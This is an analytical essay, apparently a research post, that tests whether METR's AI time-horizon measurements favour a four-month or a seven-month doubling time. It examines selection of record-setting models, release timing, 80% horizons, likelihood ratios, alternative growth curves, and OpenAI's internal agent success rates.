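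Claude 3.7 Sonnet also set a record, so a constant bias would cancel. Here the bias grows by about 0.27 doublings, which makes Opus 4.6 look about a month further ahead on the fast trend than it was. The bias would probably be smaller for two real models, since much of the error comes from tasks they share and affects both alike. It would be larger with more than two contenders. Opus 4.6 beat the slow trend by 1.96 doublings and the fast trend by 0.75, so a bias of this size can explain part of its lead over the fast trend but very little of its lead over the slow one.

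Whether a model counts as a record-setter can also depend on differences too small to be meaningful. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, and METR put its TH1 horizon at 114 minutes, against 109 for Grok 4. By the strict definition, Opus 4.1 held the record for two days, until GPT-5 came out. On TH1.1 it scored 101 minutes, the same as Claude Opus 4 and less than o3's 121, so it never held the record. The choice of definition barely affects the result here, since adding Opus 4.1 to the 2025 record-setters on TH1 changes their doubling time from 146 days to 147.

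### Release dates follow company schedules

METR dates a model by its public release, but the time between finishing, announcing and releasing a model varies. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, when METR published its score. If OpenAI had released o3 when it was announced, o3 would have preceded Claude 3.7 Sonnet by two months and would have been the natural starting point for both forecasts.

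Starting both trends from o3 on 20 December 2024 would have changed the verdict. From o3's 94 minutes, the seven-month trend reaches 283 minutes on the day Anthropic released Opus 4.5, and the four-month trend reaches 645. METR measured 289. The seven-month trend is also closer at later dates. From o3's 121 minutes on TH1.1, it predicts 7.7 hours for Opus 4.6, slightly closer to the measured 12 hours than the four-month trend's 20.9. For a 40-hour frontier in November 2026, the seven-month trend is one doubling too low and the four-month trend is 1.4 doublings too high.

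There are good reasons not to accept this alternative history. The o3 that OpenAI demonstrated in December was apparently a different model from the one it released in April, so nobody knows what it would have scored. Including o3 earlier would also have changed the March 2025 fits, making the short-term one steeper. And it is inconsistent to date one model by its announcement and the others by their release, since other companies also have models working internally before they sell them. If every company took equally long to release a model, the delay would shift every point on the chart by the same amount, so the doubling time would change only if the typical delay changed.

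The exercise does show how much the starting point matters. Going by release dates, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 121 in 51 days. If o3 came before the forecasts, so did that jump, and the remaining growth up to November 2026 has a doubling time of about 162 days, roughly midway between the two trends.

CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, a page by a non-profit that teaches the public about AI, points out that METR's chart leaves out companies' best internal models. It also says that Anthropic and Google rarely release models that spend a lot of time on each answer, while OpenAI readily does. OpenAI's lead on the 2025 chart may therefore reflect its release choices as well as its research.

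### Citing the model that fits

Each side could cite one of the two releases of November 2025. From o3 to Codex-Max, the TH1 horizon doubled every 247 days, which is slower than the seven-month trend. From o3 to Opus 4.5, released five days after Codex-Max, it doubled every 137 days, which is much closer to the four-month trend. Both calculations are correct, but the result depends almost entirely on which model comes last.

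Selection can also be less obvious. According to CivAI's page, o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Codex-Max all reached their task lengths one to three months ahead of a predicted curve. All four set records. The examples leave out Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out between GPT-5 and Codex-Max and was only a tenth of a doubling above the slow trend. This omission makes the lead look more consistent than it was.

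A forecaster can get a similar effect by moving the starting point. *AI Doubling Rate* extends the seven-month trend from about five hours in November 2025, roughly Opus 4.5's horizon, to 10 hours in June 2026 and 20 hours in January 2027. From that start, the trend predicts about 16 hours for late November 2026, which is 1.3 doublings below a 40-hour frontier. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts 8 hours, which is 2.3 doublings below. The later start makes the error one doubling smaller without changing the doubling time, because Opus 4.5 was already one doubling above the seven-month trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

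### When the 80% horizon disagrees

On TH1, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was two thirds longer than Codex-Max's, but its 80% horizon was shorter, 27 minutes against 32. The fitted curve accounts for the difference. In the March note on its modelling choices, METR gives the 80% horizon as

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Codex-Max's 80% horizon was 5.4 times shorter than its 50% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.82. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was 10.7 and β about 0.58, a much flatter curve.

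Using 80% horizons reverses the result for the 2025 models. Wikipedia's *METR* lists 50% and 80% horizons on both suites. Projected from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes on TH1, the slow trend misses the seven frontier models of April to November 2025 by an average of 0.31 doublings, and the fast trend misses them by 0.81. All of them except o3 are closer to the slow trend. Even the slow trend was too high for Grok 4, Sonnet 4.5, Codex-Max and Opus 4.5.

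On TH1.1, however, the 80% horizons fit the fast trend better, mainly because the starting point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon, fell from 15 minutes to 10. Its 50% horizon rose slightly, and most later models' 80% horizons rose. Opus 4.5's went from 27 minutes to 42 and Codex-Max's from 32 to 41, which nearly closed the gap between them. Over ten models up to February 2026, the average error is 0.76 doublings for the slow trend and 0.29 for the fast trend.

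These TH1.1 figures predate METR's March correction, which generally raised 80% horizons. It raised Opus 4.6's from 63 minutes to 70. If it also moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's back to about 15 minutes, Opus 4.6 would be exactly midway between the forecasts. The 80% result for Opus 4.6 therefore depends on whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 10 minutes or 15.

METR's finding about curve shapes could explain the disagreement between the 50% and 80% results. The version of the curve that best predicted unseen tasks gave every model the same slope, β. Each model's 80% horizon is then the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the two must have the same doubling time. On this view, much of the difference between the results is noise in the estimated slopes. METR also says that the two trends are very similar over the whole record. The 50% horizon is therefore the better basis for scoring, but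 this does not show that reliability kept pace in 2025, because a fixed slope assumes that it did.

An 80% horizon is an average over tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, so it doesn't mean that a model succeeds four times out of five on each task of that length. For example, METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

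### The data rescored

The next table applies several rules to the same measurements. All forecasts start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and errors are average absolute values, in doublings. The last column gives the doubling time from a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the measured horizons. The fit includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet except in the OpenAI row. The 2025 scores on TH1.1 predate the March correction, and the 50% scores for 2026 models and GPT-5.2 include it.

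| Rule | Models scored | Slow trend's average error | Fast trend's average error | Doubling time of fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, every measured model | 15 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 150 days |
| TH1, record-setters | 6 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 147 days |
| TH1, frontier models at 80% | 7 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 348 days |
| TH1.1, every measured model | 12 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 119 days |
| TH1.1, record-setters | 7 | 1.29 | 0.45 | 112 days |
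| TH1.1, record-setters without Opus 4.5 | 6 | 1.32 | 0.50 | 111 days |
| TH1.1, record-setters without Mythos Preview | 6 | 1.14 | 0.40 | 119 days |
| TH1.1, OpenAI only | 5 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 194 days |
| TH1.1, Anthropic only | 5 | 1.12 | 0.46 | 95 days |
| TH1.1, models to February 2026 at 80% | 10 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 157 days |

Counting every measured model on TH1 gives the slow trend a narrow win, because the list includes models that were never near the frontier. DeepSeek's two models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview all had shorter horizons than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Kimi K2 Thinking's was only slightly longer. These models fall far below both forecasts, so they are closer to the lower one. But the line fitted to all the models has almost the same slope as the line through the record-setters, so the weaker models lower the line while barely changing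 its growth rate. They seem to support the slow trend only because they are compared with a forecast for frontier models.

TH1.1 largely avoids this problem. In its January release, METR (2026) left out some models, partly because they had been far from the frontier and were unlikely to change the trend. This is reasonable for fitting a frontier trend, but it means that "every measured model" on TH1.1 is a selected group. METR's fits also include fewer record-setters on TH1.1 than on TH1, 11 compared with 17.

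Leaving out Opus 4.5 lengthened the doubling time of the 2025 record-setters on TH1 from 146 days to 177, but with the 2026 models included, leaving it out changes the figure by only one day. Mythos Preview matters slightly more, because it is the last point and its horizon is above the level up to which METR trusts the suite, but even without it the doubling time is 119 days.

The table leaves out GPT-5.4, which METR added in April. Including it could not change the result for TH1.1 as a whole. Even if GPT-5.4 had scored exactly what the slow trend predicted, the averages over 13 models would be 0.92 doublings for the slow trend and 0.45 for the fast one.

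OpenAI's row is the hardest to reconcile with the fast trend. All five of its models are closer to the fast forecast, but the line through them, from o3 to GPT-5.3-Codex, gives a doubling time of 194 days, or 175 days with uncorrected scores throughout. This is possible because o3 was already well above both forecasts, and OpenAI's later models improved slowly enough for the fast forecast to catch up with them. Adding o1, from December 2024, shortens the doubling time to about 138 days. So OpenAI's models support the fast trend if the jump from o1 to o3 is included, and something nearer the slow trend if the series starts at o3.

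Anthropic's models show the reverse pattern. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 had the same TH1.1 horizon, which put Opus 4.1 almost exactly on the slow trend. The next three models took the company well past the fast trend, and its trend line doubles every 95 days. The frontier grew steadily in the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet partly because one company took over the lead as another slowed, a change that a chart of record-setting models doesn't show. Since the forecasts, xAI has had no models on TH1.1 and Google has had only two, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were both about a quarter of a doubling below the fast trend.

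### Filling the gaps with other benchmarks

Other benchmarks can be used to estimate horizons METR has not measured, since companies usually publish some scores when they release a model. In July 2025 METR developed a method for this that works with less detailed results than its own test produces, but cautioned that the data for many of these benchmarks were less robust. Such estimates tend to show similar growth rates but different levels. Horizons derived from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace at the time, but were almost four times as long as METR's. That difference, about two doublings, is larger than the gap between the slow and fast forecasts at any point before September 2026, so a raw estimate from another benchmark can't show which forecast a model followed.

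Calibrating the estimates against METR's own results removes the difference in level, but the outcome can still be unstable. In February 2026 one analyst tried this for GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 before METR had published either model's horizon. The analyst started from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory, a technique from school testing, to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so that models that took different tests can be compared. The analyst added four newer benchmarks, for a total of ten, and used eight models that METR had measured to convert ability scores into horizons.

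The first version put Opus 4.6 far above GPT-5.3-Codex, mostly because of a very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The analyst suspected that both companies had published the benchmarks that made their models look good, and instead guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. Adding it made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, look harder. GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took a clear lead at 11 hours.

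METR's corrected figures are 12 hours for Opus 4.6, 5.8 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 6.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The guesses for the first two were each off by about half a doubling, in opposite directions, and the refitted estimate for Gemini was 0.78 doublings too high. The unadjusted first version ranked Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex correctly, and adding more data made the ranking worse. These errors are smaller than the gap of about 1.2 doublings between the two forecasts in February 2026, but the Gemini error was large enough to move that model from below the four-month trend to well above it.

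A single impressive result is even weaker evidence. After OpenAI's experimental model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, one argument for a doubling time of about three and a half months was that contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so a model that wins gold should have an 80% horizon of more than 90 minutes. OpenAI expected to release a model that capable around the end of the year, and this faster trend predicted 98 minutes for December. The longest 80% horizon METR measured for a model released by then was GPT-5.2's 55 minutes, about 0.8 doublings lower. Contest problems and METR's software tasks test different skills, and models were further ahead on the contest.

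Even an accurate calibration would not provide a new test of the trend. It converts benchmark scores to horizons using models METR has already measured, so the estimates are valid only if the old relationship still holds. If a new model's horizon were longer or shorter than its benchmark scores predict, the estimate would be wrong, and a test needs to detect that difference. Estimates for Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5 can suggest whether METR's list has left out a likely record-setter, but they should not count as measurements in the score.

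## What can agreement with a later measurement prove about the trend?

The four-month forecast beat the seven-month one, and people draw four conclusions from that, which need different amounts of evidence:

- A doubling time of seven months was too long for the period after February 2025.
- Four months is the right figure.
- Growth changed pace in 2024.
- The faster pace will last.

Measurements of models released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet test the doubling time directly. They can't show when the faster growth began, because all of those models came out after 2024, or whether it continued after the most recent measurement.

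### How strongly do the scores favour four months?

A likelihood ratio compares how probable a measurement would be under two hypotheses. Suppose the error in a horizon, counted in doublings, follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The ratio in favour of four months over seven is then

ratio = exp((e_slow² − e_fast²) / (2s²))

where e_slow and e_fast are the model's errors against the two forecasts. The value of s has to cover the uncertainty in the later model's horizon and in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, because both forecasts start there. For Claude Opus 4.6, the two standard deviations are 0.93 and 0.44 doublings, which combine to 1.03. With its errors of 1.96 and 0.75 doublings, the ratio is 4.7, so a score like this was almost five times as probable with a four-month doubling time as with a seven-month one.

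The table shows the same calculation for five models with TH1.1 intervals. The first four use METR's January figures, and the figures for Opus 4.6 include the March correction.

| Model | Error against slow trend | Error against fast trend | Combined standard deviation | Ratio for four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.77 | +0.59 | 0.57 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | +0.34 | +0.04 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
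| GPT-5 | +1.06 | +0.49 | 0.68 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +1.13 | +0.18 | 0.69 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +1.96 | +0.75 | 1.03 | 4.7 |

Together, the five models favor the four-month trend over the seven-month trend by about 9 to 1, which is about twice as strong as the evidence from Opus 4.6 alone. Multiplying their separate ratios would give 78 to 1, but the scores aren't independent. If METR underestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that one error makes all five models look fast, so it should be counted only once. Someone who began with even odds would now be 90% confident in the four-month trend, and someone who began at three to one for the seven-month trend would now be at three to one for the four-month trend.

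Including the November 2026 frontier raises the combined ratio to about 34 to 1, if that frontier was 40 hours and the figure could be wrong by a factor of four either way. This is good evidence against a seven-month doubling time, although the ratio mixes scores from two task suites.

The evidence for four months in particular is much weaker. With the same five models, the best-fitting doubling time is 113 days, with a 95% interval of 79 to 200 days. Adding the November figure changes the estimate to 120 days and the interval to 90 to 177 days, or roughly three to six months. Four months is near the middle of that range, but the data favour it over five months by only about 2 to 1.

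Published intervals are narrower. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. That fit includes models from before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which were also used to make the four-month forecast, so it describes the whole record more than it tests the forecast. Moss warns that the interval is too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

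### Why five models are not five tests

Companies build each model on what they learned from the last, so a lead over the seven-month trend carries over to later models. If o3 had been a lucky jump, every successor would still have beaten the seven-month forecast for a while, even if growth had returned to the old rate. A growing lead is therefore better evidence of faster growth than a long run of models that are ahead. The lead grew from 0.77 doublings with o3 to 1.13 with Opus 4.5, 1.96 with Opus 4.6 and about 2.3 at the November frontier.

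The models also share tasks, which could raise or lower the ratio. Errors common to every horizon cancel out, and if half the variance in each score came from such errors, the ratio of 9 to 1 would rise to almost 80 to 1. But errors confined to the longest tasks don't cancel, and if one had doubled Opus 4.6's horizon, the ratio for that model would be 1.5 instead of 4.7.

The choice of tasks may also bias the measured trend towards growth. METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years, and acknowledges that this could introduce selection bias. Such a suite contains few tasks that will stay out of reach for a decade, so steady success on it is less surprising than it looks.

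Two companies made all five models and trained them for similar work. *How to game the METR plot* says that OpenAI openly targeted the kinds of skill that METR's tasks require when it trained its Codex models. It adds that a rival could pass OpenAI on the chart by training on many machine-learning and cybersecurity prompts. If both companies made the same kind of gain from the same kind of training, their results are closer to one observation than to five.

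### Other curves through the same points

A steady four-month doubling time is one of several ways to describe the data. The table gives predictions from some of the alternatives for Opus 4.6 and for the frontier in late November 2026.

| Account | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Frontier, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 12 hours | about 40 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 7.1 hours | 37 hours |
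| Doubling every five months | 4.8 hours | 18 hours |
| Jump with o3, then every seven months | 5.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 8 hours | about 90 hours |
| S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025 | at most 3.3 hours | at most 3.3 hours |

A five-month doubling time is inside Moss's interval and just outside the one from Kinniment and colleagues, which ends at 4.9 months. The 2026 models are evidence against it. Its prediction for Opus 4.6 is slightly below that model's interval, and its prediction for November is more than a doubling too low. A longer starting horizon would remove much of this error. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 90 minutes, which METR's interval allows, the five-month trend predicts 27 hours in November, a little over half a doubling too low.

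The horizon may have jumped once and then returned to doubling every seven months. Ryan Greenblatt considered this possibility in August 2025, when o3 was the obvious candidate for the jump. Starting from o3's 121 minutes, the seven-month trend reaches 5.3 hours on the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which is the lower bound of that model's interval. By November, the trend is three times too low. The horizon doubled about every 135 days from o3 onwards. Repeating the likelihood calculation with o3 as the starting point favours four months over seven by only 3 to 1 up to Opus 4.6, and by about 9 to 1 with the November figure included. A single jump in April 2025 is therefore unlikely to explain all the later growth. Adding a second jump in early 2026 would keep the idea viable but make it harder to test.

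Under ever-faster growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Two of the four curves that Moss found to fit about equally well, a quadratic and a power law, have this property. A fifth curve, in which the horizon becomes infinite on some date, was uninformative because the data hardly moved the estimate of that date from Moss's initial assumption. In the comments, a METR researcher guessed that the best fits for all the data since 2019 would be a straight line and a power law that bends slightly upwards.

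Measurements since Claude 3.7 Sonnet show no steady acceleration. Using METR's corrected 293 minutes for Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 119 days both from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 and from Opus 4.5 until November 2026. If each doubling had been 10% quicker than the last, the frontier would have reached 40 hours in late August. METR's David Rein asked people not to make too much of the two-month doubling between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which looked like a sharp acceleration at the time. Understanding AI quotes him: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

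One comparison does point to acceleration. Moss's straight-line fit, made with data up to GPT-5.2, predicted that one-month tasks would arrive between March 2028 and May 2029. METR's November extrapolation reaches them before March 2028, whether a month means 167 working hours or 720 clock hours. Both of METR's dates fall within Moss's quadratic interval, which runs from March 2027 to October 2028. The change of task suite could account for some of the difference, and METR's dates are forecasts rather than measurements.

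Long-range forecasts depend heavily on how fast the doublings shorten. According to METR's January note on the limits of time horizons, this one parameter can move the first fully automated programmer in the AI Futures Project's model from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to set it. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong post, accepts that METR's horizons probably grow exponentially, but argues that horizons measured relative to human performance grow hyperbolically, which means towards infinity at a finite date. On that view, holding the success rate fixed at every task length understates progress towards human level. The November result doesn't count against this, because METR's measure is expected to look exponential either way.

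*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 frontier models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. The best models then had horizons of about 100 minutes, and a symmetric S-curve is at half its final height at its inflection point, so the curve should level off at around 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 was already above that on the old suite, with 289 minutes, and by November 2026 the frontier was about twelve times higher.

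Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so the fit depended almost entirely on the last few models. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon instead. The S-curve had a much lower mean squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340, but it also had an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues scored both curves on the data used to fit them, which their paper lists among its limitations.

Their second proposal treats a model's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from learning to reason step by step, each with its own S-curve. As one levels off, the other can keep the horizon growing almost exponentially. They put the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026, and expected their forecast to diverge from METR's long-run exponential after about 3 July 2026. Both forecasts were too low well before then. The long-run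 exponential reaches about five hours in July, but METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview at 17 hours in April.

These failures rule out an early plateau, but a later one remains possible. The first half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so before any slowdown appears, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. METR gives this as a reason not to fit an S-curve.

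### Did growth change pace in 2024?

A model released in 2026 can fit the four-month trend whether the faster growth began in early 2024, in late 2024 or with o3, so the evidence for a change in 2024 has to come from older models and other tests.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports a break in the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2024. The index rose by 0.352 a year before that date and 0.689 a year after it, which is 1.95 times as fast and just short of the doubling the paper used as its threshold for an acceleration. The change is close in size to a switch from a seven-month to a four-month task-horizon doubling time, which would make progress 1.75 times as fast.

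Korenblit, replying to Moss, found a break in METR's own data at about the same time. A line with a bend in early 2024 got 64% of the weight in a comparison with a straight line, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win". The slope after the bend was more than seven times the slope before it, far more than a change in doubling time from seven months to four would produce. The bend probably reflects the pause between the first GPT-4 and GPT-4o more than a lasting shift from one steady rate to another.

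The most thorough test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared eight curves on four measures: its capabilities index, METR's TH1.1 horizons, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML. It fitted each curve to the early models and predicted the later ones, then repeated the test after adding each new model. The main score was the prediction error over the following six months. This guards against flexible curves better than testing them on the data used to fit them, because a curve that merely follows noise will usually predict badly.

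Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, fit best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. Reasoning models also don't explain the April 2024 break well, since OpenAI didn't release its first one, o1-preview, until September of that year.

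WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch suggests this may be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions companies have not been training for. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace could have gone unnoticed. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and training by trial and error is easy. Epoch warns that other skills may not have sped up as much.

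METR's July 2025 study covered more domains, using published scores from nine existing benchmarks. METR's announcement gave a median doubling time of about four months and a range of 2.5 to 17 months, but the study itself puts Tesla's self-driving system at about 20 months. Models' horizon for using a computer through its screen was 40 to 100 times shorter than their horizon for software and reasoning tasks, but it was growing at a similar rate. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

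Most of those benchmarks had only an overall score, so METR assumed that success fell with task length as it did on its own suite, then calculated the horizon that would produce that score. It left out benchmarks on which longer tasks were barely harder, such as questions about videos. METR also thought it plausible that people build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, which would bias the sample towards fast growth.

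### Does "faster" need a scale with equal steps?

We can say that capability grew faster after 2024 only if we know that a step on the scale means the same amount of improvement before and after. Temperature has this property because going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same change as going from 20 to 30. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that no measure of AI has it. He compares benchmark results to exam marks, which can rank pupils without showing that one is 50% better at mathematics than another.

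Lewis found that a model's task horizon roughly doubles with each six-percentage-point increase in the share of tasks it passes. The exponential trend in horizons therefore corresponds to a nearly straight line in test scores over time, with a bend in 2024. He thinks the exponential may arise because the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. If so, steady gains in ability produce exponential gains in the horizon.

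Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719. If each extra minute counts as the same amount of progress, that one update was a larger advance than all of AI's history up to Opus 4.5. Counting in doublings avoids this odd result, but Lewis argues that nothing in the data proves that doublings are equal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a case where they are not.

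Lewis also suspects that the 2024 bend may come from the way METR's suite joins very short tasks, which take people seconds, to much longer ones. He thinks the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. Models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones at roughly the time growth appeared to speed up, so steady improvement could have produced the bend. The Epoch index may have the same problem, since benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that new models were trained for. WeirdML's straight line also fits this explanation, because WeirdML is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and the same pattern would appear if the models had really accelerated and the index had measured them correctly.

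The objection doesn't affect the comparison between the two forecasts. Both predict horizons on the scale METR used to measure them, so what a doubling means makes no difference to the score. The objection is a bigger problem for the claim that AI itself sped up in 2024. Every model since Claude 3.7 Sonnet has been well past the join between the short and long tasks. If Lewis is right about the bend, those models would have followed the faster trend even without a real acceleration, so we can't tell from the fast forecast's success whether AI sped up or the models reached a more sensitive part of the test.

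### Will the pace last?

The main argument for a slowdown is that companies can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly. When they began using it heavily in 2024, it took up only a small share of their computing power, so they could scale it up without needing much more computing power overall. A company that starts by using 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can raise that share tenfold only twice before it reaches 100%. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total computing power, which has historically increased three- to fourfold a year. That is about the slow trend's pace, so growth would fall back to its old rate. Supporters of this view expected the slowdown to begin in 2026 and be complete in 2027.

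The results of 2026 count against an abrupt return to the old seven-month doubling time. Starting from GPT-5.2's 5.9 hours in December 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives 18 hours in late November 2026, while a four-month one gives 42, close to the 40 or so that METR's update implies. A gradual slowdown is much harder to exclude. If the pace had slowed evenly over the year, from doubling every four months to doubling every seven, the frontier would have reached about 29 hours, only half a doubling below 40. Errors of that size are common for a single horizon, and the change of suite adds more uncertainty.

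A new source of growth could also hide a slowdown in gains from reinforcement learning. METR's assessment of Anthropic estimates that the pace has doubled. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets the assessment as attributing most of the continuing speed-up to AI doing research work, although Anthropic redacted the reasons. This cause would differ from the one behind the 2024 acceleration, so the chart could show the same four-month pace even if the cause had changed.

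Cotra's estimates suggest that AI assistance must keep growing to maintain the faster pace. She estimates that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress, because a model's capability also depends on the computing power used to train it. Researchers need computing power for experiments too, so in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, their labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas then run out sooner and each one takes more work, which raises her estimate for today to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

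Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which he says let the same research effort produce more progress. He also thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop AI from speeding up research. It doesn't rule out the claim that such a shortage could arise later, which he considers the most plausible version.

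## Does a four-month doubling on the test carry over to real work?

The growth rate seems to carry over better than the horizon itself. In October 2026, AI agents at OpenAI could finish about half of the research tasks that take a person a little over two hours. A month later, the best public models had a horizon of about 40 hours on METR's test, at least sixteen times as long. But success rates at OpenAI had risen fast enough over seven months to imply a doubling time of three and a half to five months. That range favours the four-month trend over the seven-month one, though OpenAI's researchers changed which tasks they gave to agents, and models still do badly on work that calls for judgment.

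### What OpenAI counted

The figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's own researchers use coding agents. OpenAI estimated how often an agent finished a delegated task without anyone stepping in, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these rates:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
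|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR gives every model the same tasks and has timed people on many of them. OpenAI's tasks are whichever ones its researchers chose to give its models at the time, and the human times are how long people were expected to take.

A failure in this count can also be close to a success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers data from January to July, reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The success rate without human help is the one to compare with METR's results, because nobody helps the model during METR's runs.

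### How fast did the horizon on these tasks grow?

Agents completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March. Even without fitting a curve, this shows that the task length at which agents succeed 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

Estimating a 50% horizon requires fitting a curve, because every success rate in both months was below half. METR's formula has two unknowns, the horizon h and the steepness β, so each month's two success rates are just enough to solve for both. If each group of tasks is placed at the geometric mean of its time range (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the March rates give β = 1.0 and a horizon of 51 minutes, and the October rates give β = 0.66 and a horizon of 2.2 hours. The horizon therefore doubled 1.4 times in seven months, or about once every five months.

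The October curve is flatter, which keeps the 80% horizon short. It grows only from 13 to 16 minutes, a doubling every 19 months. But two success rates a month are thin evidence for a change of slope, and METR found that giving every model the same slope predicted unseen tasks best. Using one slope for both months changes the answer:

| Curve | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time at 50% | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time at 80% |
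|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slope each month | 51 minutes to 2.2 hours | 5 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Same slope in both months | 37 minutes to 2.5 hours | 3.5 months | 7 to 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

The 19-month figure is very sensitive to small changes in the results. If agents had completed 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, a worse result, the fitted curve would be steeper and the doubling time at 80% would fall to less than five months. The 80% horizons are far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data, so they depend almost entirely on the slope of the fitted curve.

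The change in the task mix is a bigger problem, and The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). If a team first delegated only that kind of coding and then switched two fifths of its delegated work to training-run checks, its success rate would rise from 25% to 47% with no change in the model.

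With a single slope, if better delegation produced half of the gain in the log-odds of success, the doubling time from model improvement alone would be seven months, the same as the slow trend. The bias could also run the other way, since researchers who come to trust agents may give them harder work. Testing each new model on the same set of real tasks would separate the two effects.

### Is the gap as large as Ramez Naam says?

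In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to argue that forecasts built on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do at work. He puts the METR-style horizon at 80% success at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

Naam estimated the larger horizon in each of these ratios from the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than using a METR measurement. Such conversions can be far off, and one put Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.78 doublings too high. But a ratio of 33 is five doublings, more than an error of that size can explain.

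Naam's larger ratios are less sound because they compare the strongest model available anywhere with the models that staff at OpenAI and Google were using. For 1 September he estimated a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That puts the internal horizon at about 12 minutes for OpenAI, close to the 16 minutes from the October fit above, and about 9 minutes for Google. When Naam matched the models, the ratios were about a quarter as large.

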